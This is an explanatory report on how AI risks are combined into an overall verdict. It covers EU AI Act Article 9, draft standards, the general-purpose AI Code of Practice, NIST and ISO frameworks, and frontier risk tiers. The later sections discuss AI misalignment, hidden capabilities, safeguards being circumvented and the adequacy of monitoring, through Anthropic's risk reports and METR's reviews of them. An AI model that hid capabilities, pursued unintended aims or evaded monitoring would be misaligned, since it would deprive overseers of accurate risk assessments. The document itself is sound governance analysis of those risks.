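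| EU product footprint | No | No | Yes, within the EU | Not for the weights | Yes, within the EU |
| Medical devices | Yes | Mostly injury | Yes | Yes, from similar devices | No, a common procedure |
| Burden of disease | Yes | Yes | Partly: the World Bank and later the World Health Organization used it | For deaths and illness, not for the weights | Yes |

Five cases can't prove much, and the conditions may interact. But the table shows that medical devices come close to meeting all four conditions and still have no common formula, so the conditions don't guarantee one. The EU footprint combines 16 kinds of impact, so a common scheme can cover more than one kind of harm if someone has the authority to choose the weights. That authority is limited, because the EU's weights don't override ISO 14044's ban elsewhere.

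A rule can also be widely adopted without feedback. Nobody can observe whether blindness has a disability weight of 0.195, yet researchers worldwide use such weights. Feedback seems to matter more for whether a rule should be widely used. Lenders eventually find out who defaulted, which probably helps explain why credit ratings agree so closely, although companies also report their finances under standards that have had a century to converge.

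AI as a whole spans many domains and causes several kinds of harm, but some parts of it come closer to a single domain or a single kind of harm. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) uses CVSS version 4 to score "skills", add-ons that give AI agents new abilities. This works because a malicious skill damages data and systems much as other malicious software does, but the score wouldn't show an age gap. Hiring software is a fairly narrow domain with several kinds of harm, so it is more like the EU footprint than like CVSS.

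No organization has authority over AI worldwide. Legislators and standards bodies can set rules for their own markets, and the draft European standard for AI risk management follows the medical device approach.

AI assessors get some feedback on cyberattacks but very little on discrimination. An employer that uses Tool A sees how the people it hires perform, but doesn't see how well the rejected older applicants would have done. Interviewing a random sample of them would give the employer some idea of how often the tool was wrong, but not of how much weight to give a wrong rejection relative to a leak.

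## What do laws and standards require in the meantime?

The European Union's AI Act already requires an overall judgement of an AI system's risk, although there is no agreed method for making one. The Act sorts systems into categories by risk, and it requires the provider of a high-risk system to decide whether the system's remaining risks are acceptable.

### Categories by use, then a judgement

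Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) describes the Act's four risk categories. The Act bans systems with unacceptable risk, such as some forms of social scoring. High-risk systems, such as those for recruitment and credit assessment, must meet extensive requirements. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency rules, so chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with an AI. Minimal-risk systems, such as spell checkers, have no specific requirements.

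A system's risk category depends mainly on what the system is for. Tool A and Tool B both rank job applicants, so both are high-risk, whatever scores an assessor gives them. The category determines which rules apply but doesn't help an employer choose between the two tools.

Article 9 requires a judgment about aggregate risk. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must reduce them through design "in as far as technically feasible", control those it can't eliminate, and give users the information they need. Each residual risk and the overall residual risk must then be "judged to be acceptable". The Article provides no scale, weights or formula for this judgment and doesn't specify who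 makes it, though in practice the provider judges first.

The Article does require providers to consider how their measures interact and to strike "an appropriate balance" between them. The developer who wants to record applicants' ethnicity to test for unequal treatment has to balance fairness against privacy. A 2026 amendment to the Act deals with this case more directly. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment extends the legal basis for using sensitive data to find and correct bias, which previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. The use must be strictly necessary, and the developer has to consider synthetic or non-sensitive data first, limit access to the sensitive data and delete it promptly. These conditions restrict the trade-off between fairness and privacy but don't set a weight for either.

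Another paragraph limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Read literally, this would let a provider leave a risk out of the overall total because the provider can't reasonably reduce it. It makes more sense to apply the limit only to the duty to reduce risks, since a risk that can't be reduced can still harm people, but the text doesn't clearly say so.

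Providers must also test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand. Tool A's provider therefore can't change its threshold after finding an age gap of 8 percentage points, but it could set a threshold of 10 points before testing if that suits the tool's purpose.

### The new dates

Providers of high-risk systems don't have to comply with Article 9 yet. The main date was 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software. For systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards, the delay was partly meant to ensure that companies have standards and guidelines before the requirements apply.

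The delay matters because a system already on the market by the deadline has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. If Tool A's provider starts selling it in November 2027 and then makes only minor changes, the provider may never have to judge the tool's overall residual risk under the Act. But Orrick notes that if the tool is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030.

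### The draft European standard

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, is meant to support Article 9 with a procedure. The May 2026 draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptability "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". It has separate processes for setting the criteria for residual risks and for the overall residual risk. A later clause covers evaluating the overall residual risk.

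Under the draft's scope, damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts toward the overall residual risk only when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If an error in the hiring software wipes the employer's archive and costs it €1 million, but harms nobody, that loss doesn't count. The loss does count if the archive holds the only evidence that rejected applicants could use to challenge a decision.

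The drafters started from product safety, but one annex covers fundamental rights, including how their protection varies and how to set criteria for when interference with them is acceptable. Another annex covers objective evidence for setting the criteria. Both are optional, as is the annex of example hazards. Yet the hardest question for Tool A, how large an age gap is acceptable, is about rights.

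The standard, prEN 18228, is still a draft. Danish Standards listed a public consultation that ran until 30 July 2026, and Germany's standards body held its own enquiry on CEN-CENELEC's text from 11 September to 11 November. To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that they could skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave any comments for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18228, objections to its treatment of overall residual risk could not lead to changes until the second edition.

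### What conformity would prove

Providers have a strong reason to follow a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why. The first AI standard to reach this stage was EN 18286, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported in October 2026. It covers quality management, so following it doesn't create a presumption that providers meet the risk management requirements.

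A presumption works well when a standard contains a test that a system can pass or fail. It is harder to see what it would prove when each provider chooses its own test. Suppose the providers of the two hiring tools set these criteria for overall residual risk before they see any scores:

| Provider | Criterion | Tool A (2, 5, 2, 2) | Tool B (3, 3, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A's | The average must be below 3 | Acceptable | Not acceptable |
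| Tool B's | No dimension may score 5 | Not acceptable | Acceptable |

Each tool meets its own provider's criterion but would fail the other provider's. If both criteria met the standard's requirements, both providers could claim to conform. An employer who took conformity to mean "acceptable risk" could not use it to choose between the tools.

The presumption could cover only whether the provider set criteria properly, applied them and kept records, or it could also cover the conclusion that the overall residual risk is acceptable. The narrower reading seems better, because a standard without acceptable levels can't establish that a particular level is acceptable. An authority could then accept that Tool A's provider had followed the procedure and still object to the age gap, but it would have to base its objection on the law because the standard contains no figure to cite.

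### How far must a provider go?

The dispute over who should decide what is acceptable began before the Act was final. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, compared the Commission's 2021 proposal with the European Parliament's amendments, which they preferred. The final text took something from each:

| | Commission's proposal | Parliament's amendments | Final Act |
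|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing risk through design | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible, involving experts and outside stakeholders when relevant | As far as technically feasible |
| Remaining risk | Judged acceptable | Reasonably judged to be acceptable | Judged to be acceptable |
| Benefits of the system | Not mentioned in Article 9 | Weighed against risk measures | Not mentioned in Article 9 |

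Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that requiring developers to reduce risks "as far as possible" is unworkable because a developer can always add one more safeguard. They point to medical devices, where the Commission insisted that makers reduce risks without regard to cost. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when makers could stop reducing risks. The rule also encouraged companies to hide how they made their decisions, as some consultants told clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

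The researchers would rather have providers weigh costs openly, as courts do in negligence cases. Common law courts consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the usefulness of the activity. Lower speed limits prevent accidents, for example, but nobody imposes a limit of five kilometres per hour on all roads because it would make driving much less useful.

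To keep companies from giving their own costs too much weight, Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest a test that safety engineers call ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". A provider may refuse a safeguard only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose each of three safeguards for Tool A would prevent €50,000 of expected harm a year, and "grossly disproportionate" means costing more than three times the harm prevented:

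| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Ordinary cost-benefit test | ALARP | As far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular tests on older applicants | €20,000 | Required | Required | Required |
| Human review of borderline rejections | €100,000 | Not required | Required | Required |
| Interviews for all rejected older applicants | €500,000 | Not required | Not required | Required |

If the invented multiple were ten instead of three, ALARP would require the interviews too. Some risk managers raise the multiple as the risk gets larger. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this suits AI because it has unlikely but very grave risks.

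The table also requires a value for the harm of losing a job because of one's age. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that courts rarely balance these factors with algebraic precision, because the probabilities and values are hard to estimate. They describe the aim as avoiding an obvious mismatch between risk and precaution. That aim is realistic, but a provider and a regulator could still disagree about the human reviewers.

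The final wording, "as far as technically feasible", doesn't settle how much cost matters. Fraser and Bello y Villarino liked the phrase because the Commission had no history of interpreting it literally, as it had with "as far as possible". But they thought it would work only alongside the Parliament's other references to reasonableness, and the final Article kept only some of these. All three safeguards for Tool A are technically feasible, so a literal reading would require all three.

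*Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) reads the final Act as an ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule. On this view, a provider must keep reducing risk until the next step would be grossly disproportionate, and should be able to explain why the remaining risk is minor or outweighed. This is a sensible way to make the duty workable, but Article 9 doesn't use the phrase "grossly disproportionate", so providers can't be sure that a court would agree.

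Teichmann treats harm to rights differently from other remaining harm. The Act has no numerical limit for bias or intrusions into privacy, so an assessor has to compare them with legal standards. Remaining bias that produces systematic discrimination is probably unacceptable because it conflicts with the right to non-discrimination. For Tool A, this works like a veto because good privacy and cheap safeguards wouldn't excuse an unlawful age gap. The provider still has to judge smaller gaps that may be lawful and decide how they count towards the total.

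Teichmann also expects acceptable residual risk to shrink over time. As new techniques for removing bias become established, a provider that doesn't use them will find it harder to defend the bias that remains. This depends on what "state of the art" means. prEN 18228 defines it as currently and generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. A standard based on industry practice could also become more lenient if companies began to accept more risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted, which they attribute to competition with OpenAI.

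These tests work best for one safeguard or one risk at a time. A provider could show that every further safeguard would cost too much and still have a dangerous system. Fraser and Bello y Villarino recognise this and argue that a system may be unacceptable even after the provider has done everything possible, if its risks are too high relative to its benefits. Under medical device law, the manufacturer compares the two explicitly. Article 9 doesn't mention benefits, so it is unclear what a provider should compare the overall residual risk with. The Act's aim of supporting innovation is a reason to count benefits, but the Commission borrowed much of its wording from medical device law and left out the reference to the balance of benefit and risk, which is a reason not to.

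### Who has the standing to decide?

Fraser and Bello y Villarino object to engineers and standards bodies setting the acceptable level of risk by themselves. Providers gain financially from resolving doubts in their own favour. Standards bodies consist largely of people from the technology industry, have little experience with human rights, and make it hard for civil society groups to take part. Many such groups lack the money or aren't eligible to join. Even judges, who have the authority to balance people's rights, find doing so difficult.

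The researchers propose that regulators publish guidance on acceptability, or binding specifications if the standards prove inadequate, with input from the people affected. This would make the decision more legitimate than one based on a provider's own criterion. It could rule out criteria that nobody outside the provider would defend, but it wouldn't produce a set of weights, because regulators and affected groups can disagree too.

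The final Article 9 leaves out the Parliament's reference to outside stakeholders, so the standards process is one of the few places where they can influence the criteria. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are made. Openness would let outsiders see who argued for leaving acceptable risk levels out of prEN 18228, but they would still need a way to change the result.

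### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, based on their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic, or large-scale, risks. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, sets out one way to do this.

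The Code requires providers to judge each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk. For each risk, the provider defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do. A cyber tier might start when a model can complete a simulated attack on a company network without help. The provider must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. For risks other than the four that the Code specifies, the provider may use another kind of criterion if tiers aren't suitable.

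The provider must also add a safety margin, because testers may not have drawn out the model's full abilities, the model may improve later, and people may get around its safeguards. If the risks aren't acceptable, the provider can't go ahead as planned and must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The Code doesn't specify how to combine the separate results into the overall one. Small risks can add up, as they did for the medical device with twenty hazards, so the simplest method, accepting the overall risk whenever each separate risk is acceptable, could miss an unacceptable total. If the four specified risks are independent, a provider would have to hold each one to about 0.25% a year to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe from any of them at 1%.

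Most providers couldn't do even this calculation from their tiers, because tiers describe capabilities, not probabilities of harm. Their risk estimates may not help either, because the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* accepts verbal scores, risk matrices and probability distributions. A provider could therefore estimate cyber offence in euros and rate loss of control as "moderate", and would have to decide how many euros "moderate" is worth before adding the two.

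Before release, the provider does have to defend its conclusion in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and under what foreseeable conditions the explanation would no longer hold. The last requirement helps with an overall judgement. If a provider writes that the total risk is acceptable only while no model can plan an attack unaided, the AI Office can check that condition without agreeing on how to weight the risks.

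Someone inside the company also has to judge the overall risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's technology department, describes four responsibilities that providers must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. If one manager owns cyber risk and another owns biological risk, each could find their own risk acceptable without considering the total. It would make sense for whoever oversees both to judge the total.

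Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. Unlike a harmonised standard, the Code gives no presumption of conformity, and its text states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office can therefore reject a provider's reasoning about overall risk even if the provider has completed every step.

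### The American and international approaches

In the United States, NIST, the federal standards agency, publishes the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which is voluntary, covers every sector and has no equivalent of Article 9. It organises risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers the organisation's policies and responsibilities, "map" the context and its risks, "measure" the assessment of those risks, and "manage" the response to them. The framework also lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system, such as safety, security, privacy and fairness, but doesn't combine them into a total score.

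Organisations can adapt the NIST framework to a particular use by writing a profile based on their own requirements, resources and risk tolerance. A cautious employer could therefore reject Tool A while a less cautious one bought it, and both would be using the framework properly. This suits a voluntary guide for internal decisions, but an applicant who hears that an employer follows the framework still doesn't know how much unfairness that employer tolerates.

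NIST is revising version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revised version may therefore give some harms less attention, even if the four functions stay the same. In April 2026 NIST also published a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

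The ISO/IEC standards separate risk assessment from impact assessment. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to AI. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so an organisation starts from what it is trying to achieve. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, including both kinds of assessment.

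| Document | Status in December 2026 | Whose harm it covers | Who sets the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Law, but not yet applicable | People whose health, safety or rights are at risk | Not specified |
| prEN 18228 | Draft | The same people | The provider |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use | Society at large | The provider, who justifies it to the AI Office |
| NIST framework | Voluntary, under revision | People, organisations and society | The organisation using it |
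| ISO/IEC 23894 | Voluntary guidance | Mainly the organisation, through its objectives | The organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary guidance | Individuals, groups and society | The organisation |

The third column can change the verdict on Tool A. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 100 older applicants a year, and each loses €10,000 in pay. If only one of them finds out and wins €20,000 in compensation, the applicants lose €1 million in total before compensation, while the employer loses €20,000. An employer that considered only its own objectives could rate discrimination as a minor risk. CEN-CENELEC avoid this by stating that prEN 18228 is not for managing the risks that organisations face. An employer that assesses both kinds of risk needs to keep the totals separate, or its own savings could offset the applicants' losses.

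## How do assessors reach an overall verdict without a common scheme?

Most of these laws and standards leave the acceptable level of risk to the provider or the user, and none gives a rule for adding one kind of risk to another. Assessors still have to finish their reports, so they present each risk separately, set a limit for each one, argue in writing that the whole system is acceptable, let readers choose the weights, or rely on experts. All of these methods require someone to decide how much different harms matter, but they differ in where that decision is made.

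### Reporting each risk separately

The simplest option is to report results separately, without calculating a total. In 2022, Singapore's government launched AI Verify, a testing framework that companies use to check their systems against 11 principles, including fairness, security and transparency. Software runs technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness, and staff answer questions about the company's procedures. The resulting report presents the findings for each principle, with no pass mark or overall score.

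A report like this on Tool A would keep good privacy results from cancelling out the age gap, as would the separate results for each right that Mantelero recommends. But the employer, who may have less expertise than the assessor, would still have to choose a tool. An employer who just counted how many results favored each tool would in effect be taking a majority vote, which Tool A wins.

The provider's choices also affect the profile. If Tool A's provider tested only for a gap between men and women, the fairness page could look fine.

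AI companies report catastrophic risks in a similar way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rates each danger separately. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the company's four ratings got worse, although none went above "low". The rating for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, went from "very low" to "low". The rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons got worse because Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in a filter's coverage. Readers can see what changed and why, which a single total would have hidden. However, "low" for one danger need not mean the same chance or amount of harm as "low" for another.

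### A limit for each risk

One way to turn a profile into a verdict is to set a limit for each risk and reject any system that exceeds a limit. For the hiring tools, with a limit of 4 on every dimension, Tool A would fail and Tool B would pass. With a limit of 3, both would fail, because B scores 4 on transparency. If both tools passed, the limits wouldn't show which was better.

Developers of the most capable models use this approach for a short list of dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging consensus that company frameworks should cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. The limits usually take an "if-then" form. If a model reaches a certain level of a dangerous capability, the company must have safeguards of a certain strength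 or pause.

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The developers had to judge how much evidence would have been enough to rule this out.

The risk limits that companies set are often vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds rely on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry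 without any company exceeding its limits. The grades cover what the documents commit companies to, which may differ from what the companies do.

A limit also works only if the company can't waive it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that a critic, Nathan Calvin, objected to the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy because it dropped the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. With that flexibility, a company can correct a badly chosen limit, but it can also change one because it has become inconvenient.

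### The case for standard tiers

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to work out what a common set of limits might look like. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) sets out the results. A risk tier is a category of expected harm with responses decided in advance. For example, the tiers might be acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. If safeguards can't bring a system down to an acceptable tier, the developer shouldn't release it.

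The main argument for standard tiers is that society bears the combined risk from all companies. Each company currently defines its own levels, so nobody can easily work out the overall risk or which systems contribute most to it. If ten companies each accept a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 9.6% a year. A regulator could calculate this only if all ten had expressed their limits in the same terms.

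Caputo and colleagues propose three kinds of tier, depending on how well people can measure the risk:

- For risks with good data, such as cyberattacks, the tiers would be quantitative, in the form of an X% chance of Y harm.
- For risks that nobody can usefully quantify, experts would write representative scenarios. A scenario that came fully true would mark the top tier, and partial versions would mark the lower ones.
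- If even scenarios don't work, the tiers would depend on what the model can do.

Tiers avoid an explicit weighted sum, but whoever sets the cut-offs still decides, knowingly or not, how much one harm counts relative to another. In one illustration from the Oxford memo, an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one are both acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second are both unacceptable. If the tiers follow expected harm, the limit of what is acceptable lies between 0.85 and 0.95 insignificant harms, so a serious harm must count for between 17 and 95 times as much as an insignificant one.

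The memo also recommends safety buffers, so that a measurement error doesn't put a dangerous system in too low a tier. If a tier starts at a 1% chance of some harm and the estimate could be off by 0.3 percentage points, the assessor would move a system up once its estimate reached 0.7%. The buffers should be larger in the higher tiers, where mistakes do more harm.

Developers would assign a model's tier more than once. Before training, they would forecast its abilities and protect it against theft accordingly. They would then test it at checkpoints and again before release. After release, a new technique for getting around safeguards could move the model into a higher tier even if the model itself hasn't changed. If attackers can remove all of a very capable model's safeguards, it might belong in the unacceptable tier no matter which ones its developer adds.

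The Oxford experts left open how to link safeguards to tiers. A company could receive a risk budget and choose the cheapest safeguards that keep it within the budget, or a regulator could require certain safeguards in each tier regardless of cost. A budget encourages companies to invent cheaper safeguards, but it relies on estimates of how much each safeguard reduces risk. Requiring specific safeguards seems better while those estimates are poor, at least for basic measures such as protecting a model from theft.

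Caputo and colleagues think governments and the public should decide how much risk to accept, a decision companies now make by default. They would also like benefits to count, but only once researchers can measure them well enough to compare them with risks.

### A hazard score with no limit

The chipmaker NVIDIA does the opposite and calculates a detailed score without publishing a limit. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, explain that the company wanted risks of different kinds to be directly comparable, so that engineers could make trade-offs between them. NVIDIA gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

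risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4. Each of the other four factors is 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for harms that last longer, start faster, or are harder to detect or predict. The highest score is therefore 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

The formula measures severity by how long a harm lasts and how quickly it starts. It has no term for how bad the harm is or how many people suffer it. Here is how it might score four invented hazards:

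| Hazard | Frequency | Duration + onset | Detectability + predictability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of applicants' records | 2 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 24 |
| Age gap in hiring software | 4 | 2 + 0.5 | 1 + 1 | 20 |
| Chemical attack planned with a model's help | 1 | 2 + 2 | 2 + 2 | 16 |
| Misspelt name in every rejection letter | 4 | 2 + 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 16 |

The chemical attack ties with the spelling mistake. The age gap scores lower than the leak only because its harm is gradual. If the harm were immediate, the age gap would score 32.

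Simkin and colleagues give the example of a model that could spread disinformation. The hazard scores 49 at first and 5 after engineers block harmful prompts, limit how fast people can use the model and add watermarks. (The formula can't produce 49; the nearest possible score is 48.) They don't say whether 5 is low enough or how to combine the scores of several hazards.

At NVIDIA, the decision depends on who has to approve the product. The company rates each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings determines the level of oversight. At level 3, engineers document their safeguards and test results. At level 4, the head of the business unit must approve a detailed assessment, and at level 5 an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee, must approve it. NVIDIA would put any frontier model at level 5, though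 it wasn't developing one when it wrote these rules.

This makes the hazard score an aid to discussion and leaves the verdict to the approvers. That may be wise, given what the formula leaves out, but a committee could then approve a product with a score of 40 and reject one with a score of 10 without breaking any published rule.

### Arguing that the whole system is acceptable

In an assurance case, the overall verdict rests on an argument made in words. The verdict is stated as a top-level claim, such as "this tool is acceptable for ranking applicants for warehouse jobs". Narrower claims support it, for example that the rankings are reliable and that the tool doesn't discriminate unlawfully, and evidence such as test results supports those claims. The argument consists of the reasons why the evidence supports the narrower claims and why these together are enough to support the top one.

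When reducing one risk increases another, an assurance case can include a claim that the trade-off is justified. For example, a developer might want to record applicants' ethnicity to check for unequal treatment. The developer could claim that the gain in fairness justifies the added threat to privacy, and support this with evidence that synthetic data didn't reveal the problem, that only two people can see the records, and that the company deletes them after each test. A critic could then challenge a specific step in the argument, whereas a weighted sum would show the same judgement only as a pair of weights.

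Researchers at the University of York have developed templates for such arguments. In their ethics assurance argument, the top claim is that it is ethically acceptable to use the system in its intended context. Supporting claims cover the system's benefits, the remaining risk of harm and the limits it puts on people's autonomy. A further claim, about justice, is that these are distributed fairly among the people affected. The university's later BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument builds this into a full safety case, so that privacy and fairness appear alongside physical safety.

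The claim about justice matters for Tool A because the employer gets most of the benefit, in saved time, while older applicants bear most of the harm. The case could therefore fail on that claim even if the total benefit were larger than the total harm. This addresses Kaminski's worry that large harms to a few people disappear in a sum. But the template doesn't specify how uneven a distribution can be before it is unfair, so the people who write and review the case have to decide.

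Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a real example of such an argument. Its section on misalignment reaches an overall assessment through eight main claims. Stelling and colleagues describe three common arguments in safety cases for advanced AI: the model lacks dangerous abilities, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, and the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Anthropic uses all three. For example, it claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment. It also claims to have considered enough ways for things to go wrong. The overall assessment depends on this claim, just as a sum of risks depends on a complete list of hazards.

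The claims use verbal probabilities, so Anthropic still has to combine them. It concludes that severe, unnoticed misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support this, about earlier models, adversarially designed training, the training of the current models and the results of alignment tests. Two use "unlikely" and two use "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion only if they don't share a weakness.

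Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance that a model is severely misaligned and gets two favourable results, each four times as likely from a well-aligned model as from a misaligned one. If the two results are independent, the chance falls to about 1.5%. If the second test has the same blind spots as the first and adds no information, the chance falls only to about 6%. The verdict therefore depends on both the results and how much the assessor thinks the tests overlap.

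### Letting readers adjust the total

Another way to handle disputed weights is to let readers control them. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, which they grouped under the four systemic risks in the EU Code of Practice. Their website gives each model a score from 0 to 100, where higher means safer, and a grade from F− to A+.

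The researchers scored the models on the published questions but left those scores out of the totals, because a model might have seen the questions during training. The totals come from five changed versions of each question. Four reword it or add a follow-up, and the fifth embeds it in a realistic work scenario. A reader can choose between two ways of combining the results. The average view counts all five versions, giving the scenario as much weight as the other four together. The worst-case view takes a model's lowest score on each item and averages them.

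The worst-case view lowers every model's score, by between 14 and 37 points. It also separates models that look alike on average:

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |

Part of the fall is arithmetic. If a model answers safely 90% of the time, at random, its average score is 90. But the chance that it answers all five versions of a question safely is only 0.9⁵, or 59%, so its worst-case score would be 59. With ten versions it would be 35. The worst-case score is still informative about misuse, because an attacker can try as many wordings as they like. It is less informative if the rewording has changed the request. A human checker found that 83% of a sample of the changed versions preserved the original harm, but only 67% of those for manipulation did.

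The reader can also decide how much a model's general ability should count against it, since a capable model could do more damage if it misbehaved. The formula is:

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

Here *s* is the safety score, *c* is a measure of general capability and *w* is a weight from 0 to 1 that the reader sets with a slider. Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60, and another is less safe but much weaker, with a safety score of 60 and a capability of 20:

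| Weight on capability | Safer, more capable model | Less safe, weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.29 | 65 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 69 |
| 1 | 40 | 80 |

The weight *w* sets how much capability counts, from not at all at 0 to exclusively at 1. The safer model ranks first when *w* is below about 0.29, and the weaker one ranks first above that. Readers can use the slider to find this tipping point, but it doesn't help them decide which side of it to choose. The capability measure is also a general intelligence index, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and hopeless at chemistry would lose as many points as one with the opposite strengths.

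Some choices are harder for readers to change. One is to make each company's overall score the plain average of its scores for the four risks. In the published results, xAI ranks slightly above Z.ai, with 59.6 to Z.ai's 59.3. But xAI's worst score is 41.4 and Z.ai's is 48.1, both for manipulation, so ranking them by their worst score would put Z.ai ahead. The researchers also chose the benchmarks and decided which risk each belongs to. They published their code so that others can make different choices, though this helps only people who can use it.

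Emmerson and colleagues don't intend the scores as certificates of safety. Of the 21 people they asked to explore the site, 20 said they understood what the scores meant, but only 10 said they understood what the scores didn't represent.

### Relying on expert judgement

Sometimes experts read all the evidence and state a conclusion without a formula. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, did this in October 2026 for the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions while Anthropic checked the review.

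The assessors' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

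Jurkovic and colleagues therefore gave one verdict on the risk and another on the argument for it. The difference matters because their main reason for judging the risk low was that the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that may not be true of the next model, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

The reviewers also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. A favourable result from such methods is weak evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the risk is high, and that the methods give a "low" result 90% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A "low" result then reduces the chance of high risk only to 22%. If the methods gave a "low" result only 10% of the time when the risk was high, the chance would fall to about 5%. The reviewers didn't quantify their uncertainty, so readers can't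 tell how close their best guess was to the opposite conclusion.

METR has previously separated the question of whether a claim about risk is true from whether a report adequately supports it. Anthropic's February report argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. An assurance case can fail in this way even if its top claim is true.

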